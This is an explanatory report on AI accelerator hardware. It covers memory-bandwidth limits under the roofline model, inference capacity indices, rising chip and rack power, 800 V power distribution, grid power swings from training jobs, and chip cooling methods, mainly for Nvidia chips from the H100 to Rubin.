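Nvidia announced the rack as Vera Rubin NVL144, counting its 144 dies. It has since gone back to counting packages, which hold two dies each, and now sells the same design under the name Vera Rubin NVL72. Each package runs 4-bit inference at 50,000 trillion FLOP/s, so the rack's 72 packages reach 3.6 million trillion. Multiplying the speed of one package by 144 gives twice the right answer. NVL144 is now the name of a different, planned rack with 144 packages.

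### The roofline model

Peak speed assumes that every multiplier always has numbers to work on. These numbers come from memory chips beside the dies, which can supply only so many bytes per second. The roofline model (Williams, Waterman and Patterson, 2009) combines the two limits:

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (bytes per second from memory × FLOP per byte)

The last term depends on the program. On a graph of speed against FLOP per byte, the formula gives a sloping line that ends in a flat roof, hence the name.

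*AI Chips for LLM Inference*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 trillion bytes per second. If an H100 runs a model with 30 billion 16-bit weights for one user, it must read all 60 billion bytes of weights to produce each token, so it can write at most 56 tokens per second. Each two-byte weight is used in two operations, a multiplication and an addition, which is one FLOP per byte. The chip therefore runs at 3.35 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.3% of its peak of 990 trillion.

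Doubling the number of multipliers would not help this user at all. Serving more users would raise throughput, because the chip can read each weight once and apply it to everyone's request. To reach the flat part of the roof, the H100 needs 990 ÷ 3.35, or about 296 requests at once. The same calculation for other chips, ignoring everything but the weights, gives:

| Chip and format | Peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes/s) | Requests needed to reach peak |
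|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 990 | 3.35 | 296 |
| H200, 16-bit | 990 | 4.8 | 206 |
| B200, 4-bit | 9,000 | 8 | 281 |
| Rubin, 4-bit (training speed) | 35,000 | 22 | 398 |

A 4-bit weight takes half a byte, so each request provides four FLOP per byte instead of one. Shorter formats reduce the load on the memory as well as the multipliers, which is how the B200 could be nine times as fast as the H100 on paper without needing more requests to keep it busy.

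Training and the first stage of inference, in which the model reads its prompt, run closer to the chip's peak arithmetic rate because they process many tokens together. Memory matters most when the model writes its answer, one token at a time.

Memory bandwidth has generally grown more slowly than computing speed. An analysis republished by ALLPCB, an electronics site, found that bandwidth doubled every 4.1 years and computing speed every 2.3. Nvidia's recent flagship chips have departed from that pattern, with bandwidth rising 6.6-fold between the H100 and Rubin, or doubling about every year and a half.

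### Peak speed and delivered speed

Training can also fall well short of the peak. Chips sit idle while they wait for results from other chips, or when the software does not have the next piece of work ready. SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025) tracked the training of a model the size of GPT-3 on H100s through 2024. Better software alone raised the share of peak 16-bit speed that the chips delivered from 34% to 54%, which is about 1.6 times the useful work from the same hardware.

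In 8-bit, the share of peak throughput that training achieved rose from 29.5% to 39.5%. The peak is twice as high in 8-bit as in 16-bit, but by the end of the year switching to 8-bit made training only about 1.5 times as fast. Faster arithmetic doesn't shorten the other delays, so they take up a larger part of the total time.

Software can speed up inference as much as a new generation of chips does. The Decoder reports that Nvidia achieved a 2.7-fold gain in MLPerf, the industry's standard set of speed tests, through software alone.

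The largest models do not fit on one chip, so throughput also depends on the links between chips. Chips that share a model have to exchange intermediate results for every token, and slow links leave them idle. In Nvidia's older servers, eight GPUs share fast links. In an NVL72 rack, all 72 do, and Nvidia lists a link speed of 3.6 trillion bytes per second per GPU for the Rubin version. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the same B300-generation GPU has 1.9 times as much inference capacity in a rack of 72 as in a server of eight. Makers can repeat this step by linking racks together, and Nvidia plans to join 576 GPUs across eight racks. The benefit should shrink once a group is large enough to hold the model comfortably.

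More memory can also allow a better way of dividing up the work, which can raise throughput by more than the specifications suggest. The GB300 has about 1.5 times the memory and 4-bit speed of the GB200 and costs 1.2 times as much to run, so on those figures it should do at most 1.25 times as much work per dollar. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* measured up to 2.31 times as much on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, because the GB300's larger memory had room for a division of the work that did not fit in the GB200's. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia claims software and hardware upgrades allow Blackwell Ultra GB300 to dominate* reports that Nvidia claimed a 45% gain in throughput on the older and smaller DeepSeek R1, which is close to the 50% or so that the specifications suggest.

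Even on one machine running one model, total throughput depends on how long users are willing to wait. Nexithon Technologies quotes two results for Vera Rubin from a benchmark published in November 2026. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced 48,929 tokens per second, or 32 for each user, and a tenth of requests took more than nine seconds to return a first token. With five requests, it produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 for each user, and most answers began within a fifth of a second. Total throughput was therefore 61 times higher with 1,536 requests than with five, but each user got tokens at a fifth of the speed.

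A fair comparison between chips has to hold the quality of service constant. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that does this. The benchmark replays recorded sessions of coding agents, each up to 200 steps long, and adds agents until the system misses its targets for response time and tokens per second. It then divides the number of agents by the power the accelerators actually draw.

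Nvidia claims that on this test the GB300 supports up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200. That figure is for the most demanding of three speed targets, 180 tokens per second, at which older chips can serve very few users. Nvidia tuned the GB300 system, while Artificial Analysis configured the H200 and cautions that the H200 setup may have more room for improvement. The GB300 does support more agents per megawatt, but 20 times as many is probably near the top of the range.

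### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI built the Inference Performance Index to try to reduce all this to one number per chip, because inference can improve much more than FLOP/s suggest (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The index is the source of the earlier estimate that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year.

Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) introduced the index, which models performance rather than measuring it. It estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once on a fixed task, which *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news article, describes. Each request comes with 262,000 tokens of earlier text that the system has already processed, and adds about 1,000 new ones. The system caches its results for the earlier text so that it does not have to repeat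 the work. This cache takes up memory and, unlike the model's weights, cannot be shared between users.

A simplified example shows how strongly this favours large memories. Suppose a model has a trillion weights stored at 4 bits each, which take up 500 GB, and needs 70 KB of cache per token. Each request then needs 18 GB of cache.

| Machine | Total memory | Left after the weights | Requests it can hold | Requests per chip |
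|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 640 GB | 140 GB | 7 | 0.9 |
| 8 H200s | 1,128 GB | 628 GB | 34 | 4.3 |
| NVL72 with 72 B300s | 20,736 GB | 20,236 GB | 1,103 | 15 |

The H200 has only 1.8 times the memory of the H100, but in this example it holds almost five times as many requests, because the model's weights take up most of the H100's memory. The two chips do arithmetic at the same speed. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, they contain the same logic die and differ only in their memory.

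Epoch AI's ratios follow the same pattern. It rates one GPU in a GB300 rack as equal to about 25 H100s or 8 H200s, so an H200 equals about three H100s. By 8-bit speed, the GB300 GPU equals only 2.5 H100s or 2.5 H200s.

These ratios explain the growth in world capacity that Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The estimate covers the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.2 to 5.1. By the end of that period, Blackwell chips made up 50% of the world's 8-bit computing capacity but 73% of its capacity for agents. The interval accounts for uncertainty about how many chips makers sold and in what form, but not for the choice of task, which matters more. Short conversations need little cache, so a version of the index based on them would probably show growth closer to the 2.6-fold increase in 8-bit computing capacity.

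Epoch AI's index also doesn't account for how mature each chip's software is. When Epoch AI checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. If every chip fell short by the same proportion, growth rates would not be affected. But new chips usually have the least mature software, so the index may count their capacity some months before their owners can use it.

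Growth in capacity for agents is likely to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much of this capacity as those sold a year earlier, while total capacity grew 4.6-fold. In Epoch AI's model, Rubin has only about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300, which has eight times that of an H200. Both Rubin and the GB300 carry 288 GB of memory per package, so Rubin can't repeat the gain that came from fitting more requests into each chip. Nvidia advertises up to ten times Blackwell's inference performance per watt. That figure is higher partly because the GB300 already improved on the first Blackwell chips, and because "up to" describes the most favourable workload.

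## Why do chips and racks draw more power as they become more efficient?

Chipmakers have raised the speed of AI chips faster than their efficiency. Each generation uses less energy per operation but performs so many more operations per second that it draws more power. Designers could use an efficiency gain to make a cooler chip of the same speed, but buyers have paid for faster, hotter ones.

| Nvidia chip | Year | TDP (watts) | Peak 16-bit operations per joule (trillion) |
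|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 300 | 0.07 |
| V100 | 2017 | 300 | 0.4 |
| A100 | 2020 | 400 | 0.8 |
| H100 | 2022 | 700 | 1.4 |
| B200 | 2024 | 1,000 to 1,200 | 2.1 to 2.2 |
| B300 | 2025 | 1,400 | 1.8 |
| Rubin | 2026 | about 2,200 (estimate) | – |
| Rubin Ultra | planned | below 4,200 (upper limit) | – |

Nvidia rates the B200 at 1,000 W in ordinary servers and at up to 1,200 W in a GB200 rack, where it runs slightly faster. Figures for 16-bit performance do not reflect the B300's gains in memory and 4-bit arithmetic.

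Rack power has risen more steeply than chip power:

| Rack | Accelerators | Power (kW) | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled H100 servers | 16 to 32 | 18 to 40 | In use |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | about 120 | In use |
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | up to 142 | In use |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | up to 227 | Shipping |
| Kyber, with Rubin Ultra | 144 | 600 | Planned for 2027, reportedly delayed to 2028 |

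The lowest figure is from Ardestani and colleagues, who budgeted 17.7 kW for a rack of 16 H100s at Meta. A Russian news article, *Только одна стойка ускорителей Nvidia Kyber Ultra NVL576 будет потреблять 600 кВт* (2026), gives 40 kW per rack for the H100's generation, 120 kW for Blackwell and 600 kW for Kyber. From the H100's generation to Blackwell, the chips' combined TDP rose almost fourfold but rack power only tripled, because the equipment around each chip drew proportionally less.

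The 227 kW for Vera Rubin is the load for which the server maker Supermicro sizes its cooling, according to its *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*. In both Blackwell racks, the GPUs' combined TDP is 71% or 72% of the rack's power. If that share is the same for Vera Rubin, 227 kW implies about 2,200 W per GPU. Unconfirmed reports mention a lower-power mode at 187 kW, which would mean about 1,900 W per GPU.

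The 600 kW figure for Kyber is less certain. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, confirmed it in 2025 for a rack with 144 packages of four dies each. Nvidia called that rack NVL576 after its 576 dies, but now uses the name for a system of eight linked racks. Dividing 600 kW by 144 gives about 4,200 W per package. Rubin Ultra's TDP would have to be lower, because the CPUs and network chips also draw power.

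In July 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had slipped to 2028 because one of its circuit boards was hard to manufacture (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). Nvidia denied the delay (Tu, 2026, *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact on Nvidia's long-term rack*). The design of the Rubin Ultra chip is also in doubt. Wccftech reported that Nvidia had cut it from four dies to two because such large packages warp and too many come out faulty. But in November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026) still described it as a four-die chip. A two-die version would draw less power per package, so the 600 kW figure may not apply to the rack Nvidia eventually ships.

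### The step from the H100 to the B200

The B200 performs 2.2 times as many 16-bit operations per second as the H100. In an ordinary server, its TDP is 1,000 W, 1.43 times the H100's 700 W. It therefore performs about 1.5 times as many operations per watt (2.2 ÷ 1.43), which matches the gain in the earlier 8-bit comparison.

An H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second on 700 W. A B200 joins two dies, each of which, with its share of the memory, performs about 1,100 trillion on 500 W. One of these halves alone would have been slightly faster than an H100 and drawn almost 30% less power. Because Nvidia put two in each package, the package's power rose to 1,000 W even though the silicon had become more efficient.

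Rubin appears to continue the pattern of drawing more power while becoming more efficient. Its 4-bit training speed is 3.5 times Blackwell's, and a Vera Rubin rack draws about 1.9 times as much power as a GB200 rack with the same number of packages. On those figures, efficiency rises by a factor of about 1.8.

### Efficiency trends and chip power

The energy efficiency of AI hardware has improved by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Speed per chip has grown at a similar rate, by 36% a year in Epoch AI's 16-bit series and by 45% a year between the V100 and the B300. TDP would have stayed roughly constant if efficiency had kept pace with speed, but it rose from 300 W for the V100 to 1,400 W for the B300.

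Nvidia's flagship chips help to explain the mismatch. Between the V100 and the B300, power grew by 21% a year and 16-bit efficiency by 20%, which together raised speed by 45% a year. Power therefore contributed as much as efficiency. From the P100 onwards, efficiency grew by 41% a year, because that period includes the one-off gain from tensor cores.

The growth rate also depends on which chip the comparison ends with. Efficiency grew by 28% a year from the V100 to the 1,000 W version of the B200. It grows faster than these rates for owners who also switch to shorter number formats. But anyone who projects growth of 40% a year assumes that designers will find replacements for two sources of improvement that are largely used up.

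Even efficiency gains of 40% a year would not stop the industry's total power draw from rising. The computing capacity that makers sell each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. After dividing by 1.4 to account for those gains, the power draw of newly sold chips would still grow about 1.8-fold a year. Epoch AI finds that the record for IT power at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

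In notes on the power used to train frontier models, Epoch AI says that power per GPU grows by "only a few percent per year". This fits the older chips. The smallest training runs in its data, which presumably used one GPU each, drew about 390 W in 2011 and 570 W in 2019, including overhead, an increase of about 5% a year. TDP rose by about 7% a year between the P100 and the A100.

Since then TDP has risen much faster, by 27% a year from the A100 to the B300, and the estimate for Rubin would put the rate higher still. Developers often train models on chips a year or more old, and the Epoch AI data include Google's TPUs, so a change in Nvidia's newest products takes time to affect the average.

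Epoch AI is still right that most of the growth in training power comes from using more chips. It estimates that training drew 4.8 MW for GPT-3 in 2020 and 110 MW for Grok 3 in 2025, 23 times as much. GPT-3 was trained on V100s and Grok 3 on H100s, whose higher TDP accounts for a factor of only 2.3. The remaining factor of ten came mainly from using more chips.

### Why buyers accept hotter chips

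Electricity costs much less than the chips that use it. Epoch AI puts the price of a B200 at about $37,000. At 1,200 W and with the site multiplier of 2.5, each one needs 3 kW. Over five years at that level, it would use about 131,000 kWh, which costs $10,500 at an assumed 8 cents per kWh. That is less than a third of the chip's price, which excludes the rest of the server and the building.

Extra power can be worth buying even when it adds little speed. In Meta's simulations, raising a GB200's limit from 1,000 to 1,200 W improved performance by about 5%. On a $37,000 chip, that gain is worth $1,850, while the extra 200 W, with a fifth added for cooling, would cost about $840 over five years. An owner with spare power therefore usually benefits from running the chip at its full limit.

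Strong demand makes slow chips even more expensive. Nvidia's Colette Kress said in Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) that customers renewing multiyear rentals of the company's older Hopper chips agreed to pay up to twice the original rate. Kress also said that rents for the B300 had risen more than 60% since its introduction.

Racks also get hotter because the chips in them have to sit close together. Fast electrical signals fade over a few metres of copper cable, so a group of chips linked by copper has to fit in roughly one rack. Kyber's designers stand the GPUs on edge to pack them more densely and shorten delays, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Pushes Back Release Date For Kyber Rack Next Gen AI Computer*. Optical fibre can carry signals much farther, but converting them to light and back adds cost and takes power. Nvidia plans to use optical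 links for systems that join several racks, such as the new NVL576 (SemiAnalysis, 2026).

Buyers accept the extra heat because large linked groups serve large models better. By the Epoch AI estimate cited earlier, the same GPU has 1.9 times as much inference capacity in a rack of 72 as in a server of eight. Spreading the chips over several racks without fast links between them would make cooling easier but lose much of that gain.

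### Replacing the chips at a site with fixed power

Once a site uses all the power its connection can supply, an extra 200 W for one chip has to come from another chip. Ardestani and colleagues call power a greater constraint on AI than the supply of accelerators. The table below extends the earlier comparison for Meta's 150 MW site. The first three rows come from Meta's plan, and the last is an estimate for the same power.

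| Chips installed at 150 MW | Number of chips | Total performance (H100 site = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 at 700 W | 108,000 | 1 |
| GB200 GPUs at 1,200 W | 74,000 | 1.7 |
| GB200 GPUs at 960 W | 86,000 | 1.9 |
| Rubin | about 35,000 | about 2.7 |

The number in the last row is based on Supermicro's plan for 1,152 Rubin GPUs in every 5 MW. Each GPU has the 8-bit training speed of between eight and nine H100s. This estimate is less reliable than the other rows because it uses peak speeds, whereas Meta projected the performance of whole training runs. Supermicro's 5 MW may also cover cooling that Meta budgets separately.

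Power is 150 MW in every row, so total performance rises only with efficiency. The site also gives off the same amount of heat, but from far fewer racks. The 108,000 H100s fill 6,750 racks at 16 per rack, while the 35,000 Rubin GPUs fit in fewer than 500.

Planners can gain a little more performance by adjusting the power limits once the machines are running. Meta's engineers found that the racks drew less power than planned, so they raised the limit from 960 to 1,020 W and gained 2% to 3% in performance. They gained roughly another 2% with software that lowers the limits only when part of the supply is about to overload. Up to 10% of the power had gone unused because equipment was spread unevenly, so one switchboard could have spare capacity while another was nearly full.

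Operators with a fixed power supply increasingly compare chips by how much money they make per gigawatt. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Rises Premarket* reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that a Vera Rubin rack generates 39% more revenue per gigawatt than the best GB300 configuration. It puts the increase in profit at 42% in one place and more than 100% in another, apparently for different workloads. All of these figures are modelled, and the 39% revenue gain is well below the gain in peak arithmetic per watt.

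### From 50 volts to 800

Higher rack power also makes electricity harder to deliver. The current in a conductor is the power it delivers divided by the voltage, and the heat it loses grows with the square of the current:

I = P ÷ V

heat lost = I² × R

P is the power in watts, V the voltage in volts, I the current in amperes and R the conductor's resistance in ohms. Today's racks distribute direct current at about 50 V, usually 54 V, through thick copper bars called busbars. The table shows the current for a 600 kW rack and the power lost in a busbar with a resistance of 0.00001 ohms.

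| Voltage | Current for 600 kW | Heat lost in the busbar |
|---|---|---|
| 50 V | 12,000 A | 1,440 W |
| 800 V | 750 A | 5.6 W |

Raising the voltage 16-fold cuts the current by a factor of 16 and the loss in the same busbar by a factor of 256. Engineers can give up some of that saving to use less copper. A busbar with a sixteenth of the cross-section would have 16 times the resistance, but it would still lose only a sixteenth as much power as the thick one did at 50 V.

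Blackwell racks already strain 54 V power distribution. Busbars in the GB200 NVL72 carry more than 2,000 A and heat up under load, according to XPU.pub's *Nvidia racks using 800 V*. A Vera Rubin rack drawing 227 kW would need 4,200 A at 54 V. Nvidia calculates that a 1 MW rack at this voltage would need up to 200 kg of copper busbar. A gigawatt of such racks would need up to 200 tonnes. Some copies of Nvidia's article incorrectly give this total as half a million tons.

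Power supplies also take up space, already filling eight of the 42 slots in a GB200 NVL72 rack. Nvidia estimates that at 54 V, a Kyber rack drawing about a megawatt would need 64 slots for power supplies, more than the whole rack has. With 800 V distribution, the equipment that converts the building's alternating current can sit outside the computing rack.

Chips run at around one volt, so circuits close to them still have to step the voltage down in stages. Direct current at 800 V also needs better insulation, and it needs special circuit breakers because it doesn't drop to zero many times a second as alternating current does. Those drops help put out the electric arc that forms when a switch opens.

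In 2025, Nvidia announced plans to use 800 V for Kyber, but some sites may adopt it sooner. StorageReview describes three 800 V layouts that Nvidia offers with the Vera Rubin NVL72, each with the conversion equipment at a different point between the grid and the racks. According to Nvidia's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture*, Google and Microsoft are also helping to prepare the technology, and existing data centres will be able to adopt it.

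### Power swings in training

A large training job can raise and lower its power draw by tens of megawatts within a second. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, explains the cause and tests several remedies.

All the GPUs in a training job process their shares of the data at the same time, each drawing close to its TDP, then pause together to combine their results. During the pause, their power draw falls close to idle. For an H100, this is an almost instant drop of 80%, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on rack power supplies. If 50,000 H100s paused at once, their combined power draw would fall by 28 MW, then rise again when the next round of computation began.

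Power stations cannot follow such rapid changes, because they can take one to 90 minutes to respond to a jump in demand, according to Nvidia. Repeated swings are more dangerous than single ones, because parts of the grid have natural frequencies at which small pushes build up into large oscillations. Choukse and colleagues found that the swings in one large job were strongest between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. Long transmission lines resonate below about one cycle per second, and neighbouring generators resonate between 1 and 2.5. Large turbine shafts resonate at about seven cycles per second and above, and prolonged vibration can crack them.

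In January 2019 a faulty generating unit in Florida set off grid oscillations that stopped only when its operators disconnected it. The unit's power swings were about 200 MW and caused no serious disruption. Choukse and colleagues warn that the largest training jobs could cause much larger swings. They note that several utilities have recorded disturbances from synchronised computing, but they do not report a training job that has damaged a generator.

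The simplest remedy is to run filler work on idle GPUs. The researchers' program, Firefly, multiplies meaningless matrices whenever a GPU's activity drops. On real hardware, it could hold power as high as the full thermal design power (TDP) and slowed the training job by less than 5%. However, checking each GPU every millisecond took considerable CPU time, and a crash in Firefly could bring down the training job. Meta runs a similar program on its GB200s and measured a slowdown of less than 3%.

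Nvidia built a second remedy into the GB200. Operators can set a minimum power for each GPU and limit how fast its power rises and falls. Choukse and colleagues tested this on real GB200s with an artificial load and a minimum of 65% of TDP, but only simulated it for a real training job. In the simulation, setting the minimum to 90% increased the job's energy use by 10.5%, enough to cancel about three and a half months of efficiency gains at Epoch AI's rate of 40% a year.

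The GB200's controls cannot meet every utility's rules. The minimum can't go above 90% of TDP, and brief peaks can reach 110%, so each GPU's power can still vary by 20% of TDP. That would be too much for a utility that allowed a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW. The feature also wears out the hardware. Choukse and colleagues considered its expected life reasonable compared with a typical GPU's five years, but Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* puts it at one to two years, depending on use. Oracle chose to use software to run filler work instead.

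Energy storage wastes far less. Batteries or capacitors in the rack charge while the GPUs pause and discharge while the GPUs compute, which also lowers peak power draw. Choukse and colleagues tested this only in simulation. They recommend storage for the repeated swings during a job and the GPU's own controls for the start and end, when covering the whole change in power would take too much storage.

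Nvidia has since added capacitors that store 65 joules per GPU to the GB300's power supplies. Nvidia reports that in its own test with the same rack and workload, average peaks in the power drawn from the building fell by 30%. But 65 joules can run a 1,400 W chip for only about a twentieth of a second. If the chip's power drops by 80% for half of each cycle, smoothing the swings completely takes about 93 joules at three cycles per second and 1,400 joules at one cycle every five seconds. The capacitors can therefore remove fast spikes but only part of the slower swings that worry grid operators most.

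## How is heat taken out of a chip, and how much can each method remove?

Heat leaves a chip only because the transistors are hotter than the coolant. The most power a chip can draw therefore depends on how cold the coolant is and how easily heat can reach it. In tests with water at 40°C, cold plates have removed 2 to 3 kW from a package with several large dies, about as much as Nvidia's Rubin produces. Coolers built into the silicon have removed more than 5 kW. Heat slows some machines down, but there is little public evidence that cooling has limited the design of an AI chip.

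### The temperature budget

The transistors occupy a very thin layer on one face of the die. Their heat passes through the rest of the silicon to the opposite face, then through a thermal interface material, which is a paste or soft metal that fills the tiny gaps between two solid surfaces. Many packages also have a metal lid that spreads the heat sideways, with a second layer of interface material on top. The heat then enters a finned heat sink, where air carries it away, or a cold plate (a metal plate with liquid flowing through it), where the liquid does.

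Heat crosses each of these layers only if one side is hotter than the other. The thermal resistance of a path is the temperature difference it takes to drive one watt along it, in kelvin per watt (K/W). The resistances of successive layers add up, so:

junction temperature = coolant temperature + power × thermal resistance

The junction temperature is that of the working transistors. The coolant temperature is measured where the coolant enters.

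SlashGear's *Nvidia's New Data Centers Run Way Hotter Than You'd Expect* gives the power of a Rubin GPU as up to 2,300 W. If its junctions must stay below 95°C and the coolant arrives at 45°C, the junctions can be at most 50 degrees hotter than the incoming coolant. The thermal resistance between them must therefore be no more than 50 ÷ 2,300, or about 0.022 K/W. With coolant at 30°C, the same cold plate could remove about 3,000 W, a gain of about 46 W for each degree the coolant temperature is lowered.

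The 95°C limit is illustrative, but published limits are close to it. For one version of the H100, NVIDIA (2022) gives 87°C as the qualification temperature for the GPU, averaged over its sensors, and 95°C for the memory. *Efficient Chip-cooling using Embedded Biomimetic Microfluidics* (van Erp, Fahrni and colleagues, 2025) gives 100°C for compute dies and 85°C for memory. With a limit of 87°C, a 2,300 W chip with 45°C coolant would need a thermal resistance of at most 0.018 K/W.

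A rough calculation shows where the 50 degrees go. Suppose the 2,300 W leaves through two dies with a combined area of 16 cm². The heat flux, or heat leaving each unit of area, is then about 144 W/cm². Across a flat layer:

temperature drop = heat flux × thickness ÷ thermal conductivity

Silicon has a thermal conductivity of about 148 watts per metre per kelvin, so the temperature drops by 8 degrees across a die 0.8 mm thick. Thermal paste typically has a conductivity of only 5 watts per metre per kelvin, so the temperature drops by 14 degrees across a layer just 0.05 mm thick.

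| Part of the path | Temperature rise (°C) |
|---|---|
| Coolant warming on its way through the cold plate | 10 |
| Silicon, 0.8 mm | 8 |
| Thermal paste, 0.05 mm | 14 |
| Left for the copper plate and the transfer from copper to liquid | 18 |
| Total | 50 |

A lid would add thermal resistance and another layer of paste, which could use up most of the remaining 18 degrees. Makers now usually leave the lid off high-power AI chips, according to Electronics Cooling's *In-Package Direct-on-Chip Liquid Cooling with Lid-Compatible Manifold* (2025). That makes the package more fragile, so they put a stiffening ring around its edge.

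### How much coolant a rack needs

The coolant has to carry off the heat as fast as the chips produce it:

heat carried per second = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

*Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, an article for Nvidia (Parker, 2026), describes Rubin's coolant as three parts water and one part propylene glycol. The coolant enters at up to 45°C and leaves at about 55°C, a rise of about 10°C. Warming one kilogram of this mixture by one degree takes roughly 4,000 joules (its specific heat), so a 227 kW Vera Rubin rack needs 227,000 ÷ (4,000 × 10), or 5.7 kg of coolant per second, which is about 340 litres a minute.

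Air has a specific heat of about 1,000 joules per kilogram per degree, and a cubic metre of it weighs only 1.2 kg. Even if the air warmed by 15 degrees, the same rack would need about 12.5 cubic metres of it every second, more than 2,000 times the volume of liquid needed. To pass through the front of a rack 0.6 m wide and 2 m tall, the air would have to move at about 37 km/h.

Faster flow also cools the chip better, because the coolant warms less on the way through. Doubling the flow would cut the 10-degree rise in the budget above to 5 degrees. But pumping power is proportional to flow times pressure, and pushing twice as much liquid through narrow channels takes about twice the pressure, so doubling the flow requires about four times the pumping power.

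### Heat flux and hot spots

Spreading the same power over more silicon makes the heat easier to remove. When Nvidia went from one die to two with the B200, power per package rose by 43% but the average heat flux fell. The flux has since risen again. The table assumes that each die in the two-die packages measures about 8 cm², close to the largest that lithography machines can print, and that all the heat leaves through these dies. The true averages are somewhat lower because the memory produces some of the heat.

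| Package | Power (W) | Compute dies | Average heat flux (W/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 | 1 | 86 |
| B200 | 1,000 | 2 | about 63 |
| B300 | 1,400 | 2 | about 88 |
| Rubin | 2,300 | 2 | about 144 |

Stacking dies raises the average heat flux. Two 500 W dies of 8 cm² each have an average flux of 63 W/cm² side by side, but 125 W/cm² if one sits on top of the other. Heat from the lower die also has to pass through the upper one. Feng, Tang and colleagues avoided this in *Two-phase Liquid Cooling of Vertically Stacked High-Power Chips* by boiling water inside both dies of a stack. They reached 126 W in one die and 140 W in the other, far below the power of a single accelerator die today.

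AI chips already contain stacks of memory dies, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The many layers of an HBM stack conduct heat worse than solid silicon, and memory often has a lower temperature limit than the processor, so it can reach its limit first. Samsung tried bonding the layers directly, copper to copper. In a liquid-cooled package with two GPU dies and eight stacks, this lowered the memory's total thermal resistance by 7.7%, according to *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026). Samsung estimates that the package could then draw about 4% more power at the same temperature.

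Some parts of a die also produce far more heat per square centimeter than the average. Electronics Cooling reports that the busiest circuits can reach about 1,000 W/cm², while the average for high-power AI chips goes up to about 200 W/cm². If a whole die ran at 1,000 W/cm², the temperature would drop by 100 degrees across the paste in the earlier example. The drop at real hot spots is smaller because they are small and their heat spreads sideways through the silicon before it reaches the paste.

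The hottest spot still limits how much power the chip can draw. Van Erp and colleagues discuss an earlier test in which researchers cooled an Intel i7 desktop processor by pumping water between tiny pins in the silicon. The average core had a thermal resistance of 0.20 K/W, and the hottest had 0.45 K/W. At the average resistance, the chip could draw 400 W for an 80-degree rise, but its hottest core would warm by that much at 178 W.

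### Air

The i9, another Intel desktop processor, allows a comparison of four cooling methods on the same model of chip. van Erp and colleagues tested channels etched into the silicon, and took the other results from an earlier study. They calculated how much power each method could remove if the junctions were 70 degrees hotter than the coolant:

| Cooling method | Power (W) | Thermal resistance (K/W) |
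|---|---|---|
| Air and heat sink | 150 | 0.47 |
| Water and cold plate | 190 | 0.37 |
| Immersion in a boiling fluid | 280 | 0.25 |
| Channels in the silicon | 420 | 0.17 |

The i9's die measures 1.8 cm², so these wattages do not apply to an accelerator with nine times the area, because thermal resistance in kelvin per watt falls as the area grows. Cooling methods can be compared fairly only on the same chip.

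Air is a poor coolant, so air cooling needs a large surface. A heat sink spreads the heat over many thin fins, and fans blow air between them. Better heat sinks have raised the limit far above the 130 W that the National Research Council's committee once gave for a microprocessor. NVIDIA's *HGX B200 PCF Summary* lists both air and liquid cooling as options for a board of eight B200s, each configurable up to 1,000 W.

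With air at 30°C and a chip limit of 95°C, the whole path from chip to air can have a thermal resistance of at most 0.065 K/W at 1,000 W, and only 0.028 K/W at 2,300 W. Taller fins would lower the resistance, but the chips would have to sit farther apart, which lengthens the links between them. Stronger fans would also help, but fan power rises with roughly the cube of the airflow. Fans can take up to 25% of the power in thin CPU servers, though the share is lower in GPU servers.

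Air cooling also depends on room temperature. Dell's *PowerEdge* support note warns that the A100 GPUs in one of its four-GPU servers may slow down when the surrounding air reaches 28°C, because they can then reach 85°C under full load.

### Cold plates

Most liquid-cooled AI machines use single-phase cold plates, in which the coolant stays liquid. Manufacturers shave thin parallel fins from a block of copper, leaving channels as narrow as 0.06 mm. These channels expose the liquid to a large area of metal and keep all of it close to a wall. The coolant contains corrosion inhibitors.

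*Two-Phase Micro Cooling Integrated In An Internal Heat Spreader* (Betsema, Boerboom and Rops, 2026) compares air cooling with a commercial water-cooled cold plate on an AMD server processor running at about 390 W. With air at 20°C and the fans at full power, the junctions reached 88°C. With 20°C water flowing through the cold plate at 0.9 litres a minute, they reached 49°C. The cold plate's thermal resistance was 0.08 K/W, less than half the 0.17 K/W measured with air cooling.

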